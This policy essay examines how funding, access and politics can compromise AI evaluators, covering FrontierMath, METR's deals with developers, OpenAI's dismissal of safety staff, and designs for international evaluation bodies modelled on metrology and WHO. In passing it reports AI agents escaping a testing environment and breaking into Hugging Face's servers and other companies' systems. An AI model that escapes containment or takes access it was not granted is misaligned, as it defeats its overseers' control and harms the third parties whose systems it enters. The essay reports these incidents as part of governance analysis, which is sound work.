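In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It kept most of them private so that they would not end up in models' training data. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

Epoch AI did not at first acknowledge in its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's support either. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and most of the solutions, but Epoch AI was holding back about 50 solutions.

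Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not trained on them or used them to guide o3's development.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had probably given the model more computing time in its own test, and the two tests used different versions of the model and different selections of problems, so the difference in scores is not evidence of cheating.

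The held-back solutions were meant as a check on training, like the problems that Zhang and colleagues kept in reserve. But with scores near 25 per cent, the gap between a group of 50 problems and a group of 250 would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A developer could therefore gain a good deal from the solutions without being detected by this check.

Somebody had to pay for the problems, and few organisations besides AI companies had both the money and a use for them. The worse fault was that readers of the December score did not know who owned the test. If they had known, they could have waited for a result on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

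### Evaluators who need access

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has protected itself well against financial influence. It relies mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models. It also still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot provide.

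In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. The companies let it examine their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR agreed to let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also let the companies remove confidential details, and it told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

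METR admitted that its need for good relations had affected smaller decisions too. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may do more harm than dropping such claims. The malaria programme was useful to buyers because it published scores by product name, and a report that avoids comparisons cannot help anybody choose between developers.

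In return, METR could release its public report without the companies' approval, which some earlier agreements had required. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes.

According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues who can question a finding.

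METR depends on developers for access, but it has still criticised one in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR's review, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument (METR 2026). This is one case, and outsiders cannot tell how often METR has held back criticism.

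Apollo Research, another evaluator, does the opposite and generally charges companies a market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets three limits: the fee may not depend on the result, the company may not give Apollo other grants or investments, and staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. These rules address bribery and personal gain, but Apollo still has a reason to want another contract, which is the same pressure a laboratory faces under WHO's Option A.

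### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and earlier episodes during training.

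METR published its findings in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company and the three people it fired give different reasons for the firings. Korbak reported being told, in person and not in writing, that the cause was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI objected to Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and its IT department had not removed when asked. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

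OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules for handling information. It has not published the details. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot disclose without exposing private or commercial information, and all three researchers have an interest in an explanation that flatters them. But the dismissals may affect evaluators in the same way whoever is right. An outside investigator learns a great deal from employees who know where the relevant records are. If those employees believe that a colleague lost a job for talking to METR, they will probably say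 less, even if OpenAI never changes METR's formal access. The researchers also feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing METR's work.

### Competitors as evaluators

Companies in the same industry have the skill and equipment to test each other's products. This was part of the appeal of the assurance laboratories that the Coalition for Health AI proposed for medical software. The coalition's members include Microsoft, Google and hospitals. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress objected that the plan could let large organisations set the tests for smaller competitors. The coalition's defenders pointed out that small companies were also members and that the laboratories would have to disclose their commercial ties.

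Disclosure is a weak answer to this objection. A hospital that runs a laboratory may own part of a start-up or be developing its own software, and a small company that learns of the conflict from a disclosure form may still have no other laboratory to use. WHO's rule is stronger because it requires the work to move to another laboratory when a conflict is significant.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic is unlikely to have bent the o3 finding in its own favour, since it rated a rival's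 model above its own.

In 2026 the companies and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement to do this again. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the proposed terms. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. They abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

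In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) suggests why such a deal is difficult. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A written warning from a rival would also help anyone who later sued the developer for releasing the model anyway. The first company to agree would take on that risk while others avoided it, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires it of every company.

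Ehsan also raises the opposite worry, that two leading companies could certify each other and keep smaller ones out. Each would have a reason to go easy on the other, because the other would evaluate its model next.

### Governments as evaluators

A public institute does not need developers' fees, but it answers to ministers. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

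The White House then called for tests of whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did this much more than American ones. CAISI asked both the same questions, so the comparison may well be accurate. But the questions were about narratives from Beijing, so they did not test whether American models repeat falsehoods from Washington.

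Elected governments are entitled to decide what their institutes study, and a change of priorities is not in itself capture. The change becomes a problem when readers assume that the institute's list of questions is a neutral account of what matters. A foreign government would have particular reason to doubt an institute that tests models from that government's own companies on questions chosen by a competitor.

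Public institutes can also depend on developers. CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. A developer that disliked the findings could presumably decline to renew its agreement.

### Which remedies close which channel?

| Remedy | Channel it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees and assigned evaluators | Money | The evaluator may still need the company's cooperation |
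| Legal right of access | Access | The company may still choose which employees and records are easy to find |
| Publication of every result | Publication | Somebody still chooses the tests |
| Cooling-off period before joining a company | Staff | Employees may own shares or have friends there |
| Repeat checks on evaluators' work | Leniency in the measurements, whatever its motive | A check of the same narrow test has the same blind spots |

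The best evidence for the first remedy comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. About half of the plants, picked at random, received a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor got a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

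Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

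The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. WHO's Option B has the first two features but not the third. WHO's coordination charge also gives companies a reason to prefer the option in which they pick the laboratory. Charging the same for both options would remove that incentive.

AI evaluators could adopt the Gujarat system if there were enough of them. Random assignment achieves little when only two organisations can run a difficult test, and developers would have to admit whichever evaluator they drew. Rechecking may be easier, since a second team can rerun a frozen model or mark a sample of the first team's logs. An industry-run body could also pool fees, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports talks about such a body. But pooling would do little good if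 the companies paying the fees also chose the tests and controlled the reports.

Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's findings on 74 registered antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative results and 11 in a form that made them look positive, while 22 did not appear at all. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 per cent.

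Making researchers register their plans in advance seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to state in advance what they would measure. Treatments had also improved over the decades, which made further gains harder to find, so registration may explain only part of the drop. An AI evaluator could similarly publish the name of each model it agrees to test and the date by which it will report. Outsiders could then notice a silent exit like METR's.

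With a legal right of access, an evaluator would no longer have to stay on good terms with a developer to do its work. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a developer that refuses access. METR already helps the Commission's AI Office with technical methods under a contract. But access to a model would not have protected Korbak, whatever the true reason for the dismissal. Such protection would require a right to interview employees and safeguards for those who answer.

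The closest evidence on staff comes from credit ratings. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts gave inflated ratings to companies they later joined, but not to the other companies they rated. A cooling-off period makes such moves less attractive, but in AI it could also make evaluators' jobs less attractive, because many people who can test an advanced model could earn far more at the company that built it. A ban on evaluating a likely future employer, similar to Apollo's rule about financial interests, would deter fewer recruits, but it would depend on staff admitting that they were looking for a job.

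None of these measures prevents a funder or a minister from keeping an awkward question off the list. An evaluator can reduce that risk by taking money from several sources and publishing why it chose each test. Institutes in different countries could also add questions that another government would rather leave out.

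## What kind of body could run shared AI evaluations across countries?

Institutes in several countries can ask questions that one government would rather avoid, but buyers and regulators need someone to make sure the results can be compared. In diagnostics, several organisations divide this work.

### Six jobs

| Job | Who does it for diagnostic tests | Who does it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the test material | NIBSC and other centres for WHO's standards, CDC for the malaria panel | Whoever wrote the benchmark, often a company |
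| Set the protocol | WHO | Each evaluator, with advice from the Network and NIST |
| Check the evaluators | WHO's auditors and organisers of proficiency testing | Nobody on a regular basis |
| Test the products | Laboratories on WHO's list | Developers, national institutes and private evaluators |
| Publish the results | WHO | Whoever ran the test, within the terms agreed with the developer |
| Decide what follows | UN buyers, the Global Fund and national regulators | Mostly the developer, and in the EU also the European Commission |

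Dividing the jobs among different organizations protects the results. A laboratory that tests an HIV kit does not decide whether the kit passes. WHO makes that decision, but it cannot license the kit in any country. An AI developer that tests its own model before release, however, may do all six jobs itself.

Governments have begun to obtain their own test material. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's new testing programme uses exclusive data. Companies supply other material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that should help American agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. NIBSC has no comparable tie to the makers of virus tests.

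The widest gap is in checking evaluators. The joint exercises revealed large differences between institutes, but no organisation requires evaluators to take part in such exercises or to correct any problems found.

### A network of national institutes

The Network has existed since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members met in San Diego in December 2025, where they dropped "safety institutes" from the name and made the science of measurement their main task, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The narrower task probably makes cooperation easier, since governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to calculate a margin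 of error.

The Network has no power to demand a model from a developer, order a member to test one or make anyone publish. It can produce shared methods, but members have to negotiate them. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluators should state their purpose, let others repeat the work and consider different languages and cultures. They did not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be.

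They also left open how much to publish about dangerous abilities. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has since proposed "selective disclosure", in which an evaluator publishes its aims and methods but withholds material such as biological or cyber test data.

The members' resources differ greatly. The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of the Commerce Department and assesses new AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

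CAISSI has also been unstable this year. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House.

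Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In practice, the other nine members can't compare their results with reports that CAISSI does not publish.

New members could make the Network less dependent on any one institute. In September 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed a national AI safety institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). But a new institute does little to help test unreleased models unless developers give it access.

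### Mutual recognition, as in metrology

National measurement institutes faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Many American regulators accepted an instrument only if its calibration could be traced to NIST, the American institute, even when the manufacturer was abroad. This was slow and expensive for foreign companies, and it gave NIST work it did not want. The institutes of the major trading nations responded by making separate agreements with NIST, often after the two institutes had compared measurements (Henson, 2015, *The CIPM MRA*).

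If each pair of institutes needs a separate agreement, ten institutes need 45 agreements and 98 need 4,753. Small countries were also at a disadvantage because they traded too little for a large partner to give them priority.

AI evaluation may now be at this stage. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will share sensitive reports partly through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not to the Five Eyes.

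The measurement institutes' solution was a single arrangement for all of them. Directors of institutes from 38 countries, together with two international organisations, signed it in Paris on 14 October 1999. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew it up, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates it. An institute earns recognition in three ways:

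1. It takes part in comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing.
2. It runs a quality system, which other institutes or accreditors review in full at least every five years.
3. It declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from its own region review the claim, and then experts from other regions do so.

Approved claims go into a public database, and the other institutes agree to recognise them. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) states that only one institute per country may be responsible for each capability.

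The most important comparisons are called **key comparisons**. Expert committees choose them to test the main techniques in a field, so that nobody has to compare every instrument and every range. A key comparison produces a reference value. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) defines an institute's **degree of equivalence** as its difference from that value, together with the uncertainty of the difference:

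*d* = institute's value − reference value

Not every institute can join a worldwide comparison, so regional comparisons link the others to it. Suppose institutes A and B measure the same travelling weight in a worldwide comparison. A's result is 10 micrograms above the reference value and B's is 4 micrograms above. B then measures a second weight in a regional comparison with C, and C's result is 3 micrograms below B's. If B's error has stayed the same, C's result is equivalent to 1 microgram above the worldwide reference value (4 − 3). A and C therefore differ by 9 micrograms (10 − 1), although they have never measured the same weight.

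Any change in B's error would carry over directly into C's result, so the arrangement calls for several institutes to take part in both comparisons. The regional comparison does not change the worldwide reference value, but BIPM gives the degrees of equivalence from both comparisons the same status.

The arrangement is legally weak. It is a technical agreement between directors that creates no rights or duties in national or international law, and each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements. Regulators are free to ignore it, but they and their institutes have used it to avoid repeating work. For example, a Korean company was building two oil platforms for use in Russia, with some 10,000 measuring instruments that had to meet Russian requirements. The Russian institute accepted calibration in Korea because both countries took part in the arrangement. The Korean institute,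 which has an interest in showing the arrangement's value, says this saved $16 million.

The arrangement also includes rival countries. NIST's *Information about the International Comparisons Database* confirms that NIST, the US national institute, signed in 1999, and China's national institute takes part too.

The agreement took a long time to create. CIPM noticed the problem in 1983, governments adopted the principles in 1995, and the directors went through drafts line by line before signing in 1999. Many institutes disliked the idea of routine peer review, and some had no formal quality system. The first wave of comparisons lasted until the end of 2003, and until 2005 in chemistry.

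The arrangement's success then created a workload problem. By 2015 the database listed almost 24,000 capabilities, and a few leading institutes did most of the work of running the comparisons and reviewing the claims. Their directors had expected a heavy load at the start but not a permanent one. The European regional group held 45 per cent of the listed capabilities and the African group 2 per cent. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) proposed changes, and BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* reports that the institutes had made most of them by the end of 2018. By 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

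In an AI version of this arrangement, an evaluator could seek recognition for a named kind of test, such as running school maths benchmarks with an uncertainty of one percentage point. A frozen model would replace the travelling weight, and proficiency rounds would provide the comparisons. If an evaluator did badly in a round, the others could suspend its recognition for that test, as the measurement institutes have been able to do since about 2005. They would need a deadline for fixing the fault, because some entries in the metrology database stayed suspended for long periods.

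An AI comparison could be much faster than one in metrology, because models don't have to be shipped. Three institutes compared their results on Llama 3.1 within about two months. It would also go out of date faster, since evaluators' methods and the models they test change within months, while a good calibration weight hardly changes over years.

Linking regional rounds would be harder. The example with the weights works because B's error stays about the same from one weight to the next. An evaluator that prompts models poorly might score one model nine points too low and another accurately, so its result on the first would be little help in interpreting its result on the second. Using several linking evaluators and several models would help show whether the errors were stable.

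Evaluators would also earn recognition more easily for running a fixed test than for searching for dangerous abilities, where skill in elicitation matters most. The institutes could agree that an evaluator runs a benchmark correctly without agreeing that it would find a model's hidden ability to help with a cyberattack.

### A central agency

A central agency for AI could work like WHO's prequalification unit. It would set the protocol, choose or approve the evaluators, and own and publish the results. It would not need a large laboratory of its own, because the evaluators would do the testing, as WHO's listed laboratories do for diagnostics. It also would not need power over developers if important buyers or regulators used its list.

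A shared agency would appeal most to countries without an institute of their own. Most UN members are outside the Network and have no way to test an advanced model. Developers might also prefer one thorough test to ten that partly overlap. An agency that answered to many governments would also be harder for any one of them to silence.

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues for building expertise in many places and connecting it. Separate bodies set the internet's technical standards, allocate its addresses and coordinate its names, and no single organisation runs it. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them exchange information. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to have common standards, accreditation, secure ways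 to share findings and controlled access to models, so that a result from London is comparable with one from Nairobi.

The comparison is weaker because a few companies control the most advanced AI, as Komaitis partly acknowledges. Network owners had a strong reason to follow the internet's standards, because a network that ignored them could not connect to the others. An AI developer, however, loses little if two evaluators cannot compare their results on its model, and it may even benefit by quoting the better result.

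There are three main objections to a central agency.

A central agency could be too slow. WHO's target for a full assessment is 270 days of its own time, and developers often replace a model sooner than that. WHO's update of the guidance on reference materials took 13 years. To reduce delays, a central agency could do only the work that changes slowly, such as setting protocols and checking evaluators, and leave the tests to institutes that can start at once. It could also copy a rule from metrology, under which a region loses the right to review a claim if it does not say within three weeks that it will.

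A report that explains how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. An agency with nearly 200 member states would have to decide which of them could read the report, and governments would hesitate to give the agency the details. They could instead give it only a summary that includes, for example, the test used, the result and the uncertainty. That would be enough for a warning, but other members could not check the finding. Two institutes with the necessary security clearance could repeat the test and confirm the summary.

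A central agency would be a single point of failure. If it lost its funding, made a mistake or came under political pressure, every country that relied on it would suffer. CAISSI suddenly stopped publishing, and malaria lot testing shrank after a single grant ended. If one of ten separate institutes fails, the others can carry on. But only a few of the ten can test the most advanced models, and evaluators that all use the same faulty benchmark will make the same mistake. A central agency could reduce the risk by sending important work to two laboratories and giving every member a copy of its records.

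### Neutral testers in third countries

The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems, but a third country might test them for both. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, a ZDNet Korea report, 김 (2026) quotes Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, as saying that Korea intends to volunteer if the two countries ever need such a tester. Kim Myung-joo called this a hope for now, since Korea would first need the technology and skill to evaluate frontier models. Kim considers Britain the leader in this work and says Korea has spent two years trying to catch up.

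Diagnostics offers an old precedent. After the First World War, experts from both sides left their common standards for sera with the institute in Copenhagen. Denmark had been neutral, and its institute had the skill to look after the standards. But the sera were not secret, whereas the weights of an advanced model are among a company's most valuable possessions and may matter to national security.

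A neutral tester would have to convince both the United States and China that it could protect their models from theft, including by each other. A secure enclave could hide the weights from the tester, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so the two countries might struggle to agree on the hardware.

Korea's neutrality is also open to doubt. It is an American ally, belongs to a Network that excludes China, and has AI companies that compete with American and Chinese ones. China might prefer a different host. The United States and China could each nominate a tester, and both testers could run the same protocol on both countries' models. Neither government could easily dismiss matching results as biased, and any disagreement would at least show them which measurement to examine.

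If both governments promised to run a particular safety test before releasing a model, a neutral tester could also check that the developer had run it on the released version. This would require less access to the model and less skill in elicitation than testing the model's abilities.

### The four designs compared

| | Network of institutes | Mutual recognition | Central agency | Neutral tester |
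|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement between governments, no treaty | Arrangement between institutes, no treaty | UN mandate or a new treaty | Consent of the countries whose models it tests |
| Membership | Ten members, without China | Any institute that passes the reviews | Potentially every UN member | A host and the countries that accept its results |
| Cost | Each member pays for its own institute | The same, plus staff time for comparisons and reviews | Dues, donations or fees from developers | The host, or the countries that use it |
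| Speed | Already running | Years to set up, unless members start with a few tests | Probably years to set up | Quick with consent, impossible without it |
| Independence | Each institute answers to its own government | Peers check an institute's competence more than its motives | Free of any one government, but not of its funders | Depends on the host's alliances and industry |

The designs can be combined. The Network is the natural place to start mutual recognition because it already has member institutes, but a small central office would have to run the comparisons, as BIPM does. A neutral tester would be more convincing if it had already done well in such comparisons. The least expensive next step would be for a few members to recognise each other's results on one or two fixed benchmarks and admit other institutes that met the same conditions, including some from outside the Network.

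None of the designs guarantees access to unreleased models. Under mutual recognition, other countries accept one evaluator's results, but someone still has to persuade or compel the developer to give that evaluator access.

### What would make the results count

Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, told ZDNet Korea that producing a document is different from producing authority. WHO's list has authority because large buyers use it. AI evaluations could gain authority in several ways.

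A government's purchasing rules could limit it to models that a recognised evaluator has tested, and its contracts could name the exact version. This needs no new international law, but it would probably influence AI companies less than similar rules influenced makers of malaria tests, because donors and public buyers made up much of the market for those tests. Most of an AI company's customers are private, and a company could decline the government's business.

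The EU has gone furthest in using market access law to require AI evaluations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers normally evaluate their own models, although the Commission can also order its own evaluation. If the Commission accepted results from recognised institutes abroad, developers would have a reason to cooperate with those institutes.

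Under **national licensing**, a government could prohibit developers from releasing a model until a regulator had approved it. A small country could base its decision on another country's evaluation, much as national regulators use WHO's reports on diagnostics. It would still have little bargaining power alone, because a developer might leave its market.

The United States had no such law in early December 2026, but Congress was considering three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators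 inside AI companies.

AI testing in the United States is voluntary for now. President Trump ordered a framework for testing models' hacking abilities on 2 June, and officials completed it by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September, CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so foreign evaluators can't check whether their own tests are comparable. That month Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

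**Insurance.** An insurer could refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, without an independent evaluation. Similarly, American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen this incentive by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Insurance works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage in a year, so the expected damage is $100 million. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has an expected payout of only $100,000, a thousandth as much, so it has far too little reason to demand a thorough test. Insurers are better placed to require tests for common and moderate harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

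### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Support for shared evaluation grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal, published in full as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of ability.

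The next day, the call's signatories came from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed, Komaitis reports. The call commits signatories only to "explore" an institution, so signing it does not mean supporting a central agency.

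The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) is more specific about evaluation. It lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and recognised that the Network could help make results comparable. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and test results.

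If the signatories do this, readers will be able to see where two evaluators disagree about the same model. But the declaration has no deadlines, and developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Google, Meta, the United States and China are not among the signatories.

The two texts also have different supporters. Five of the Network's ten members were on the September list as Finland published it, and four signed in Paris. Canada was the only member on both lists, and South Korea and the United States were on neither.

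On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very short for setting up a new treaty organisation. The metrology arrangement took four years to go from agreed principles to signature, even though the institutes involved already shared a system of units. A year might be enough for a first set of comparisons between evaluators. Britain could pursue this during its G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to broker a global AI agreement.

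China's participation remains the largest uncertainty. The United States has proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents, but China had not announced a position as of late September, ZDNet Korea reported. Under such a system, each government would also have to trust the other's account. China could join technical comparisons without joining the Network if the organisers used models that anyone can download, several of the best of which are Chinese.
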